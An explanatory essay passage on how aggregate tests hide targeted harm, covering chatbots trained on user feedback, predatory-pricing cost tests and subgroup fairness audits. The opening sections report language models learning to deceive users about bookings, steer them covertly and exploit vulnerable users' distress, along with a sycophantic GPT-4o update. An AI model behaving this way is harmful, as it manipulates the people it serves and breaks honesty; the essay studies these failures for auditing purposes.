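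The other approach was to filter the training data. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, judged each conversation, and the researchers removed those it found harmful. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version clearly did best. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model instead learned to talk customers out of booking, which is harder to recognize as harm than a false confirmation. When one user wondered whether subtitles might be tiring at a film festival, the model suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass.

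Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data does not let good behavior offset harm, as a limit on average harm does, but it failed for other reasons. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often missed subtle steering, even with explicit instructions about what counted as deception. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, yet the trained model still produced such replies. The researchers suggest that the model extrapolated. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable replies, training can make a model more indulgent than any reply in the filtered data. If so, removing every harmful example would not be enough to prevent harmful replies.

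### Objections and replies

All the users in the training were simulated. The gameable ones were unusually consistent, because they rewarded only validation of what they wanted to do, whereas real people are moody and rarely give feedback. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behavior can emerge, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use. They also argue that the simulated feedback need only be realistic for a small minority of users, since a small minority was enough to produce the behavior. This is a good answer to the objection that most people don't act like the gameable users, but it depends on the model being able to identify the minority who do.

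Training on real users' feedback in these situations would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers instead cite a study with human participants from about the same time, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on people's ratings could teach models to convince them that wrong answers were right. Those raters were evaluating answers rather than seeking help, so the study supports the claim that such training creates a general incentive to mislead people, but not the claim that models learn to target vulnerable people.

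The models were small by current standards. The researchers repeated the basic experiment, but not the 2% condition, with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior again rose sharply. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, since the cause is imperfect feedback rather than a flaw in KTO. Their attempts at longer conversations, of up to ten turns, neither support nor contradict this expectation, because training became unstable.

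### Later experiments

The closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that larger models do not always do more harm. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of the environments. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the replies to them were than the replies to others. As models got larger, this gap shrank in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) but grew in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

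To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy-talk. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to therapy-talk's only when the notes also stated the user's vulnerability and the two kinds of user wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to be more cautious when a prompt states that someone is vulnerable, but better at exploiting a vulnerability they can infer from the person's writing. This weakens the objection that planted labels made targeting artificially easy, at least when gameable users are common.

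The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their ratings, so training could reinforce only behavior the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the best ten of 160 conversations for KTO, so a single rare but popular harmful reply could enter the training data. Two models without safety training developed large gaps in therapy-talk, while safety-trained models of the same size developed small gaps or none. Safety training therefore offers some protection when the method stays close to what the model already does.

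Testing models before training did not reveal which ones had that protection. Three models in the Qwen family began training with no gap in therapy-talk, and one of them ended with a larger gap than the family's two smallest models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined also predicted harm poorly. A sycophancy benchmark predicted harm well in action-advice but not in therapy-talk.

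Newer commercial models can also target vulnerable people without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as company chat assistants with hidden instructions to promote the option they would not otherwise recommend. One airline customer, for example, had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or its opposite. Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and 12 of those used the customer's distress or money troubles as an argument for it. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

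Across the nine open models, a plain instruction to promote the option raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who said they had plenty. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they didn't understand the product fared slightly better than those who said they did, which an auditor choosing vulnerable groups by intuition would probably not have guessed. The experiment shows that models can use a disclosed weakness against someone when that serves their goal, but it does not test whether user feedback would teach them that goal.

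### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

One commercial case involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and does not estimate how much of the effect came from the clicks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

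Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The update changed ChatGPT's general behavior, so this failure is not an example of a good average hiding harm in a small subgroup. OpenAI's account does not single out any kind of user as the target. The company found that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The case is evidence that a major developer has trained on users' clicks, and that a model can pass aggregate tests and still be withdrawn by its maker within days. Breaking down the A/B results by subgroup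 might not have helped, because the test measured users' approval, which the new reward signal encouraged.

The problem was probably easier to discover because it was broad. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. If these resemble the public benchmarks, they may catch another broad failure, but the model trained with only 2% of users being gameable would have passed them.

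## How targeted price cuts pass predatory-pricing cost tests

Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for decades in predatory-pricing cases. In predatory pricing, a dominant firm sells below cost until a rival leaves the market or stops competing hard, then charges more than it could have while the rival was competing hard. Competition is also meant to produce low prices, so courts have to distinguish predatory prices from those that are merely low. They mostly use a price-cost test, which compares the firm's price with a measure of its cost. The test is simple when everyone pays the same price, but when a firm cuts its price only for the customers it might lose, the result depends on whose prices the court averages.

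### Why courts compare price with average variable cost

The best-known price-cost test comes from a 1975 article by Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner. *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (Cheng and Nowag, 2023) explains that Areeda and Turner started from marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that sells a unit for less than its marginal cost would have been better off, in the short run, not producing it. Areeda and Turner saw no rational justification for a dominant firm to charge such a price.

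Accountants don't normally calculate marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner proposed average variable cost as a substitute. This is the costs that change with output, divided by the number of units sold. A bakery's spending on flour and hourly wages rises with the number of loaves it bakes, but its rent does not. If a loaf sells for less than the flour and labor that went into it, the bakery would lose less money by closing for the day. According to Edlin's *Predatory Pricing* (2018), a court can conclude that a firm selling below average variable cost is trying to exclude or punish rivals, unless the firm has a better explanation. In Edlin's view, a price above average variable cost is much weaker evidence of innocence, because the firm may still be giving up profit to hurt a rival.

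Using average variable cost in place of marginal cost has other weaknesses. At high output, average variable cost can be well below marginal cost, so a firm can pass the test while losing money on the last units it sells. The test also lets a firm with expensive machinery and few workers charge very low prices, because its variable costs are low, even if a rival with more workers is just as efficient overall.

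In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case between cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove that the defendant's price was below an "appropriate measure" of its costs, which the Court did not define. Plaintiffs also had to prove that the defendant had a good enough chance of recoupment, which means recovering its losses through higher prices once competition had weakened. The Court heard no argument against either requirement because the plaintiff's lawyer had accepted both. Edlin points out that this lawyer was Areeda, whose article had proposed them.

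The recoupment requirement rests on a belief that predation is seldom profitable. Robert Bork, a judge and antitrust scholar, argued that the predator loses more than its victim because it sells more. If a firm with 90% of a market and a rival with 10% both sell at the same loss per unit, the larger firm loses nine times as much. The rival only has to wait, and a firm that foresees this would never start. Bork's argument assumes that the predator has to cut its price for every customer.

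### A price cut for one customer in ten

Suppose a product has a variable cost of 10 per unit, and 1,000 customers each buy one unit a month from the dominant firm at 15. A rival enters and offers the product at 8. Of the customers, 900 are loyal and will stay at 15. The other 100 are marginal customers, who would switch to the rival. The firm offers those 100 a price of 7 and charges everyone else the same as before. Its average price is

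(900 × 15 + 100 × 7) / 1,000 = 14.2

The firm's average price is well above its unit cost of 10, so it passes a test based on that average, although it charges marginal customers 7 and loses 3 on every unit it sells them. Cheng and Nowag explain that revenue from loyal customers, whose prices the firm never cut, inflates the average. The rival has to charge less than 7, because the only customers it can win already pay that price.

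The firm had other ways to respond to the rival. Ignoring fixed costs, they compare as follows:

| Response to the rival | Average price | Loss on below-cost sales | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the marginal customers go | 15 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Charge marginal customers 7 | 14.2 | 300 | 4,200 |
| Charge everyone 7 | 7 | 3,000 | −3,000 |

Only the last response fails the test. A firm would also be least likely to choose it, since it costs 7,500 a month to keep 100 customers whom the targeted cut would keep for 300.

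The arithmetic resembles the dilution formula for harm rates. Let *a* be the share of customers who get the targeted price, *m* the margin above cost that the others pay, and *d* the amount by which the targeted price is below cost. The average price is at or above cost as long as

*a* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *d*)

If the firm earned a margin of 5 on other customers and charged marginal customers 3 below cost, it would pass until marginal customers made up more than 62.5% of the total. If they made up 10%, it could give them the product free and still have an average price of 13.5. A test based on average price is especially easy to pass because a high margin on one sale offsets a loss on another, as in "safety compensation" in language-model training.

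### What a smaller loss does to recoupment

Suppose the rival gives up after a month. The firm raises the marginal customers' price back to 15 and earns 500 a month from them, which recovers its loss of 300 in less than three weeks. If it had charged everyone 7, it would need six months at the same 500 a month to recover its loss of 3,000, not counting the 4,500 it would have stopped earning from its loyal customers. Targeting turns predation that would have been reckless with a single price into a modest investment that the firm can abandon if it doesn't work.

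Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, makes a parallel argument against three reasons why US judges consider predation implausible: the larger firm must bear outsized losses, nobody will believe its threat to keep selling below cost, and rivals will come back once prices rise. Leslie replies that pricing algorithms can find rivals' customers and offer low prices only to them, commit to a price war in ways that people cannot, and provide new ways to recoup losses, such as locking customers in. Cheng and Nowag cite this article and thank Leslie for detailed comments on theirs, so the agreement between the two articles is not independent confirmation. Both arguments concern what algorithms make possible, not how often firms use them this way.

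A smaller loss is easier for the firm to recoup, but it can make recoupment harder for a plaintiff to prove. Cheng and Nowag illustrate this with a firm that has 100 customers, a variable cost of $50 and a price of $100. When a rival enters, the firm cuts its price to $20 for 30 marginal customers. It loses $900 on them and makes $3,500 on the other 70, for a total profit of $2,600. A court that looks at actual profits would find no loss to recoup, so it would reject the claim without considering whether the rival could compete.

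The alternative is to compare the firm's profit with what it would have earned by making room for the rival. Cheng and Nowag assume that it would then have sold 80 units at $85, for a profit of $2,800. By that standard, the firm gave up $200 by cutting its price, so it did have something to recover. They consider this comparison sounder in theory but concede that it is hard to use, because a court would have to estimate what prices and sales would have been without the price cut.

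US courts more often examine the structure of the market instead of doing the calculation. If new firms can enter easily, or existing rivals can expand, a predator will probably not be able to keep prices high for long enough to recover its losses. Cheng and Nowag point out that this reasoning assumes the losses are large. A firm that has lost 300 needs a much shorter period of high prices than one that has lost 3,000, so predation may be feasible even in a market that looks too open for it. Courts would also have to ask which firms can target customers. An entrant with good data could offer its lowest prices to the dominant firm's loyal customers, whom that firm relies on to pay for the price war.

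One justification for the recoupment requirement is that customers as a whole benefit if the predator never recovers its losses. Leslie objected, in work that Cheng and Nowag discuss, that the customers who get the low prices may not be the ones who later pay the high prices. In his argument, the two groups differ because customers come and go. Targeting separates the groups even if the customers stay the same, because marginal customers get the discount and loyal customers are the easiest to charge more afterwards. The requirement therefore involves a second average, in which savings for one group can cancel out losses for another.

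Cheng and Nowag conclude that US courts have little reason to keep the recoupment requirement. Part of their argument concerns algorithms that learn from experience which prices are most profitable. If such an algorithm is designed only to maximize profit and sells below cost, they argue, it must have predicted that the loss would be recovered, so courts need not examine recoupment separately. This goes too far because, as they note, learning algorithms also test prices that seem unprofitable in order to gather information, so a price below cost may be only an experiment. A low price that persists after the algorithm has had time to learn would be better evidence that it predicted recoupment.

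EU law has never made plaintiffs prove recoupment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) explain how it applies the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant position. Under them, whether the firm can recover its losses is irrelevant to a finding of abuse, although the Commission may consider recoupment as one factor among others.

### Uber's "Hell" program

Cheng and Nowag's main case study is a program at Uber, known internally as "Hell", which the press reported in 2017. It targeted drivers who also worked for Lyft, a competing ride-hailing company. Uber collected data on which Lyft drivers were available in an area and combined them with data on its own drivers at the same place and time. Over a longer period, an algorithm could identify the drivers who appeared in both sets.

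Uber then offered those drivers more rides than others, and special bonuses for completing a certain number of rides in a week. The drivers did not know that they were treated better because they also drove for Lyft. Drivers who worked only for Uber got nothing extra, since they were not about to leave. Cheng and Nowag think collecting the data was probably illegal in some jurisdictions.

Here the targeted people were suppliers, so they were offered higher pay instead of lower prices, but the economics are otherwise similar. Lyft could have raised pay, demanded exclusivity or recruited more drivers, but without a comparable way to identify the drivers at risk of leaving, it would have borne the extra cost for all its drivers. Losing drivers would also have made Lyft less attractive to passengers, because waiting times depend on how many drivers are nearby.

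The case is good evidence that a firm can sort people by whether they might defect without their knowing it, but it is weaker evidence of predation. A price-cost test would have to establish that Uber paid these drivers more than their rides were worth. Cheng and Nowag give no figures for the bonuses, so their account doesn't show whether it did. They also acknowledge that it is much easier to find out whether a driver works for a competitor than how much a customer would pay, and in 2023 they considered fully personalized pricing more a theoretical possibility than a reality. However, their argument requires only that a firm can roughly separate marginal customers from loyal ones.

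### Averaging over the customers at risk

The most direct fix is to leave loyal customers out of the average, as Cheng and Nowag recommend. In the running example, marginal customers pay an average price of 7, which is below the cost of 10, so the firm fails the test. But someone has to decide which customers are marginal. If the firm's own software classifies them, a court can use its records. Otherwise, Cheng and Nowag would identify marginal customers by the price cuts they received when the rival entered.

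If a court selects customers because they paid low prices, those prices alone don't show predation. Some of the customers may have received a discount for an innocent reason, such as a promotion for a new product or a sale of stock about to expire. The timing of the cuts helps to distinguish these cases, and an experiment might too. Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), proposes that courts run learning algorithms suspected of collusion in a simulated market to see whether they settle on a strategy of rewarding and punishing competitors' prices. A court could adapt the idea to predation by running a pricing algorithm with and without a new rival and recording which customers' prices fell when the rival was present. This behavioral audit would not need the firm's own labels for its customers.

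Even a test limited to the narrower group can miss predation if it averages prices over time. Suppose an algorithm charges marginal customers 7 in the one week out of four when the rival is advertising, and 15 in the other three. Their average price over the month is 13, so the firm passes again. Cheng and Nowag warn that an algorithm may move in and out of predatory prices so often that nobody can say when the predation began or ended.

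In its 2009 guidance, the European Commission assessed rebates by isolating the "contestable" portion of demand, meaning the part that a customer might realistically buy elsewhere. Cheng and Nowag cite this method as a model for price cuts too. According to its web page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission has since replaced that guidance with the guidelines of September 3, 2026. The new guidelines keep this approach for retroactive rebates, which apply to everything a customer has bought once its purchases reach a threshold.

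Suppose a business customer buys 100 units a month at a list price of 15, and the dominant firm refunds 0.80 per unit if the customer buys all 100 from it. The average price is then 14.2. The customer needs at least 90 units from the dominant firm, perhaps because its own clients insist on the brand, so it could buy only 10 from a rival. If it switches those 10, it loses the whole rebate of 80. To make up for that loss, the rival must charge 8 less per unit than the list price, or 7. This effective price is below the unit cost of 10, so an equally efficient rival would lose money by matching it.

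The result depends heavily on the estimate of contestable demand. If the customer could switch 20 units instead of 10, the same rebate would be spread over twice as many units and the effective price would be 11, which passes the test. The European Commission accepts that different estimates can reverse the outcome. When the data are too poor for a reliable answer, it relies on other evidence instead of the price-cost test, such as the firm's market power and the size and duration of the rebate.

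### What the Commission's guidelines allow

For ordinary price cuts, the Commission's guidelines treat prices below average variable cost as predatory. Prices between average variable cost and average total cost, which includes fixed costs, are predatory if they are part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. Prices above average total cost are not predatory.

The guidelines describe "selective predation" as an effective strategy, because cutting prices only for particular customers or market segments reduces the dominant firm's profits less than cutting them for everyone. The Commission also does not have to prove that the low prices covered any particular share of the market, so a court has no reason to dismiss a case merely because the targeted group was small.

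The crucial choice is whose prices to average, and the guidelines let the Commission decide according to the circumstances. It can apply the test to all products or customers together, or to each separately. In its 2019 decision against the chipmaker Qualcomm, it examined the price of each chipset for each of two strategically important customers. The EU's General Court upheld that approach in 2024. According to the guidelines, a test that grouped products or customers together might also have been possible in that case. This flexibility is useful when a firm's costs are hard to divide, but it means that the guidelines do not require a narrow test.

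The cost in the comparison needs to cover the same sales as the price. The Commission often prefers average avoidable cost, which is the cost per unit that the firm would have saved by not making those sales. Suppose the firm in the running example leased an extra machine for 100 a month to supply the 100 marginal customers. Its variable cost is still 10 per unit, but its avoidable cost for those customers is 11. A targeted price of 10.50 would pass a test based on variable cost but fail one based on avoidable cost.

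For the upper threshold, the Commission may use long-run average incremental cost. This adds costs the firm incurred earlier for the product, such as development costs, but excludes costs it would have had without the product. Cheng and Nowag note that lawyers could disagree about whether incremental cost includes a firm's spending on the customer data and pricing software that make targeting possible. Avoidable cost probably does not include this spending, because the firm would have collected the data and built the software anyway.

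### The extra flights in *United States v. AMR*

US courts have been warier of alternative cost measures. In *United States v. AMR* (2003), the Department of Justice accused American Airlines of adding flights to drive out low-cost competitors. According to Edlin, American's own planning models had projected that the extra capacity would be unprofitable. Its chief executive had said that if the low-cost carriers were going to stay, there was "no point to diminish profit". Yet nobody disputed that American's prices were above average variable cost on each route as a whole.

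The department proposed several narrower or more demanding comparisons. One of them asked whether profits on a route fell after the airline added capacity. The appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, was open in principle to measures other than average variable cost, but it rejected this one because it could condemn flights that were profitable. The court explained its objection with an invented route, in millions of dollars:

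| | Before the extra flight | After the extra flight |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing flights | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| Revenue from the extra flight | 0 | 1.0 |
| Operating cost | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Profit on the route | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The route as a whole made money, and so did the extra flight, counting only its own revenue of $1 million and cost of $0.5 million. The court therefore saw nothing predatory. Edlin replies that the extra flight also took $0.6 million from the airline's other flights, through lower fares or passengers who switched flights. Counting that as a cost brings the total to $1.1 million, more than the flight earned. His arithmetic is right, and an airline that cared only about that year's profit would not have added the flight.

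Examining only the extra flight would not have revealed the sacrifice, because the loss appeared elsewhere on the route. With targeted price cuts, by contrast, if loyal customers go on paying 15, the firm loses nothing on them, and almost the whole sacrifice appears in its sales to marginal customers. Cheng and Nowag conclude that the long dispute over whether to count lost profits on existing sales will matter less where firms can target precisely.

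There are good reasons to be cautious about comparing profits before and after. In the running example, the firm's monthly profit falls from 5,000 before the rival enters to 4,200 after the targeted cut. But the firm would have lost 500 of that to the rival without any price cut, and only 300 comes from selling below cost. Edlin concedes that the two losses are hard to separate when a firm acts soon after a rival arrives. Cheng and Nowag report a more basic objection from Einer Elhauge, another antitrust scholar. If lost profits count as costs, a firm may break the law simply by failing to earn as much as it could, even if each of its prices covers the cost of making the product.

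### Defining predation by targeting

Campbell and Sandman, in *A New Test for Predation* (2004), propose dropping the cost comparison. Under their rule, a firm with market power commits predation if and only if it targets some of its rivals, or those rivals' customers, and not others. The rule permits a price cut that applies to everyone, even if the price falls below average variable cost.

Campbell and Sandman reason that predation is as unattractive as Bork believed when a firm cuts prices for everyone, because the firm loses revenue on all its sales. But a firm that cuts prices only for a rival's customers keeps its revenue from everyone else and can use it to keep paying its fixed costs. In the running example, the targeted cut lowers the dominant firm's revenue by about 5%, from 15,000 to 14,200, and leaves the rival with no customers. The rival could respond with its own targeted cuts,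 but Campbell and Sandman argue that a small firm has to expand much more, relative to its size, to do the same damage to a large one.

The rule is practical because a court need not measure costs. It would also reach targeted prices above cost, which no price-cost test can. Edlin describes such a case from his own experience. In 2004 bepress, a company he had co-founded, began to compete with the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which charged institutes high fees to announce their research papers by email. Bepress charged less and quickly attracted customers. SSRN then matched its price for anyone who considered switching, and bepress left that market. Edlin was an interested party, but the episode illustrates his point that an incumbent with a better or more widely used product can exclude a rival without selling at a loss. SSRN did not need an algorithm to do this, only a way of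 knowing which customers were about to leave.

It is less clear how far the rule would protect a new entrant. Campbell and Sandman see no harm to competition until the dominant firm has taken business from a rival. If the rival had already signed up the 100 marginal customers and the firm won them back at 7, the rule would apply. If the firm offered them 7 before they left, as in the running example, it could argue that it had taken no customers from a rival, although the effect on the rival would be the same. Campbell and Sandman also granted in 2004 that targeting might be rare. Cheap data on individual customers have weakened that assumption, and with it the case for the rule as one that would affect few firms.

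The Robinson-Patman Act already prohibits some forms of price discrimination in the US, but Campbell and Sandman consider it easy to evade. It does not cover services, and it lets a firm match a competitor's offer, so it exempts almost every price cut made after a price war has begun.

### The case for permitting selective discounts

Firms compete by making better offers to people who might go elsewhere. A phone company that gives a discount to a customer who threatens to cancel is not necessarily trying to drive out a rival. In the running example, the marginal customers each save 8 a month, or 800 in total. That saving is certain, while the later price increase is a prediction. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1983 that antitrust law very rarely rejects such "birds in hand" for the sake of "birds in the bush".

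A ban on targeting would probably not give loyal customers the lower price. Extending that price to them would cost the firm thousands a month, so it would sooner lose the marginal customers, who would then buy from the rival at 8 instead of paying 7. The ban would cost each marginal customer 1 a month, which is small compared with the 7 they save because the rival exists. That cost would be larger if the rival were inefficient and could survive only with the court's protection.

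Edlin replies to Breyer that the firm charged these customers 15 until the rival arrived. If rivals expect a targeted price cut as soon as they enter, they may stay away, and then customers will never get the price of 7. In that case, the low price is no more certain than the future benefits of competition. This reply is strong when the discount is purely a response to entry, but weaker when a firm offers discounts continually to keep its customers from leaving.

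Narrow tests also produce more false alarms. A large firm may make thousands of individual offers, and some will be below cost because a salesperson misjudged a deal or the accountants assigned too much of a shared cost to one customer. A firm that has to justify each of them may find it safer to offer fewer discounts. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), a critique of the European Commission's new guidelines, argues more broadly that EU law is still too ready to intervene against successful firms, even when their conduct may bring consumers substantial benefits. For price cuts, the risk is smaller than this suggests, because the guidelines exempt any price above average total cost. Below that level, however, a firm has little room to argue that its prices left competition undistorted. According to the Commission, the EU courts have never accepted that defense from a dominant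 firm accused of predatory pricing.

A reasonable compromise would be to average only over customers whose prices fell after the rival entered, and to require evidence that the cuts persisted and followed the rival's customers. The campaign in the running example would meet that standard, but a few bad deals would not.

### Where price tests and harm audits diverge

A pooled price test hides the targeted customers just as an aggregate audit hides a harmed subgroup. In both cases, examining the small group separately helps.

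But an auditor who searched the firm's prices for the worst-treated subgroup would find the loyal customers, who pay more than twice as much as the others. The evidence of predation is in the low prices offered to the marginal customers, who would seem to be treated best. Comparing the prices shown to different shoppers would give the same impression. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, the model harmed the users it singled out, and a grader could find the harm in the conversation.

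A price below cost suggests that the firm is making a sacrifice because it expects something in return. At first, the low price harms only the rival. Customers are harmed later, if the rival leaves and prices rise. They may be the same 100 people paying 15 again, the 900 loyal customers paying 16, or people who entered the market after the price war. An auditor who checks prices during the price war can measure the sacrifice but has to predict the harm, and the rival may be gone by the time the harm shows up in prices.

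## Auditing a rich class of subgroups

Averaging over a smaller group exposes harm only if the auditor picks the right group. In a predatory-pricing case, the price cuts help identify that group. An auditor of a hiring tool or a chatbot usually has no such clue and has to guess or search. Kearns and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on fairness gerrymandering, proposed searching a rich class of subgroups. Such a class is a very large or even infinite family of groups defined by rules of a stated form, such as all combinations of race, sex, age and disability. They worked out how much data the search needs and why no fast method is likely to succeed in every case.

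### A classifier that looks even by race and by sex

Their example is a population of Black and white men and women in which all four combinations are equally common. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

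An audit by race finds no difference, and neither does an audit by sex, yet the four combinations of race and sex are treated as unequally as possible. Each combination is a quarter of the population, so an auditor can miss the unequal treatment of even a large subgroup by averaging it with people who are treated the opposite way.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, link the example to a real lawsuit, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. Five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated specifically against Black women. The court would not let them sue on behalf of that combined group, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

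The judge's worry also arises in statistics. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count the combinations that a European audit might have to cover in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 subgroups, even without age. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that an auditor cannot simply treat each combination as a new protected group, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each contains few people.

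An audit that stops at combinations of two attributes can also miss harm. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no attributes, each independent of the others and evenly split, and a classifier accepts people who have an odd number of them. Among people with the same values for any nine attributes, half have the tenth, so half are accepted. An auditor who checked every combination of up to nine attributes would find a 50% acceptance rate each time.

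### The subgroup standard and its certificates

Kearns and colleagues' standard multiplies each subgroup's size by how far its treatment deviates from the average. In the notation of the dilution formula, a system meets the standard if every subgroup in the class satisfies

*a* × |*h* − *H*| ≤ *γ*

where *a* is the subgroup's size, *h* its rate, *H* the overall rate and *γ* a limit that the auditor chooses. For Black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The product has a simple meaning. It is the number of members whom the system accepts beyond, or short of, what the overall rate would predict, as a share of the whole population. With *γ* at 1%, no subgroup may have a surplus or shortfall of more than one person per hundred in the population.

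Kearns and colleagues apply the standard to acceptance rates and to false positive rates. For false positives, a subgroup's size counts only the members whom a correct decision would have rejected. Hsu and colleagues note that the same method works for other measures, such as error rates, so an auditor could also use it for rates of harmful answers. The standard measures only differences in these rates, so a chatbot that harmed everybody would meet it perfectly. An auditor who cares about harm therefore also needs a limit on the average rate.

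An auditing algorithm for this standard either declares the system fair or returns a certificate, which is a specific subgroup on which the system breaks the standard. Its guarantee uses two limits, such as 2% and 1%. If some subgroup's product is 2% or more, the algorithm must, with high probability, return one whose product is at least 1%. If no product exceeds 1%, it must answer "fair". The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the largest product falls between the two limits.

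A certificate can be hard to find but is easy to check, because anyone can draw a new sample, calculate the subgroup's rate and compare it with the average. The developer also learns whom the system treats differently, which an overall average does not reveal. The auditor needs only the system's decisions and the attributes that define the subgroups, plus the correct decisions if the audit concerns false positives. The auditor does not need to know about any other inputs the system uses, such as consumer data bought from a broker.

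### Why the class must be restricted

The class cannot include every possible subgroup. In the insurance example, 70 of 5,000 answers were harmful. The people who received them form a subgroup with a harm rate of 100%, and every system that harms anyone has a subgroup like it. With enough attributes, such as birth date and postcode, an auditor could write a rule that picks out exactly those people, but the rule would be useless on next year's policyholders. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model memorizes its training data instead of learning a pattern. They criticize an earlier method by Zhang and Neill for risking overfitting by searching all possible subgroups.

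The flexibility of the rules matters, not their number. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest group of people from which the rules can pick out every possible subset. Rules of the form "older than *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, although there are infinitely many values of *t*. For any one person, some rule includes them and another leaves them out, but for two people of different ages, no rule includes the younger and leaves out the older. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 18 attributes with a threshold have a VC dimension of 19.

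To estimate the product for every subgroup in a class to within an error *ε*, an auditor needs a sample that grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by *ε*², so halving the error quadruples the sample. For subgroups defined by combinations of *d* yes-or-no attributes, the sample grows in proportion to *d*. Going from 18 attributes to 36 multiplies the number of full combinations by 262,144 but about doubles the data needed.

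Auditing a rich class of subgroups partly preserves the two advantages of an aggregate audit. The auditor needs only a list of attributes and a form of rule for defining subgroups from them, not a theory of who might be harmed. If the auditor fixes the class in advance and collects enough data, the firm also keeps some protection against someone who divides the data until something looks bad.

But an audit with this restriction can miss some uneven treatment. In the example with ten attributes, the system accepts everyone who has an odd number of them, which is half the population. The product for this group is 25%, but "has an odd number of these attributes" is not an ordinary combination. The combinations of all ten attributes do reveal the unevenness, but each contains only about 0.1% of the population, so its product is about 0.05%. An audit of combinations with *γ* at 1% would therefore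 pass this classifier.

### Small subgroups escape the limit

Weighting by size is a serious drawback when harm is concentrated in small subgroups. No rate can deviate from the average by more than 100 percentage points, so the product of a subgroup's size and its deviation can never exceed its size. With *γ* at 1%, a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of the population passes the audit however badly the system treats it.

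The optimizer in the earlier illustration, which had a 1% limit on average harm, harmed everyone in subgroup A and a quarter of B. Under the subgroup standard, its policy gives these figures:

| Subgroup | Size | Harm rate | Deviation from the 1% average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 100% | 99 points | 0.495% |
| B | 2% | 25% | 24 points | 0.48% |
| A and B together | 2.5% | 40% | 39 points | 0.975% |
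| C | 97.5% | 0% | 1 point | 0.975% |

All the products are below 1%, and they would be however this population was divided. The harm inside a subgroup is part of the total harm, so *ah* is at most *H*, and therefore *a*(*h* − *H*) is at most *H*(1 − *a*), which is less than *H*. A subgroup that suffers less harm than average cannot have a product above *H* either. Any system that keeps average harm within a limit *t* therefore meets the subgroup standard if *γ* is *t* or more. The subgroup standard adds something to a limit on average harm only if the auditor sets *γ* below the average harm rate.

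An audit with a smaller *γ* can detect harm in smaller subgroups. In the chatbot experiments, when gameable users were 2% of the population, a model that harmed all of them and nobody else would have a product of 1.96%. An audit with *γ* at 1% would expose it, provided the class contained a rule that picked out those users. To expose A, *γ* must be below 0.495%. For a subgroup of one person in 10,000, *γ* would have to be below 0.01%. By the bound above, that takes about 10,000 times as much data as a *γ* of 1%, although the bound overstates the data needed for very small subgroups.

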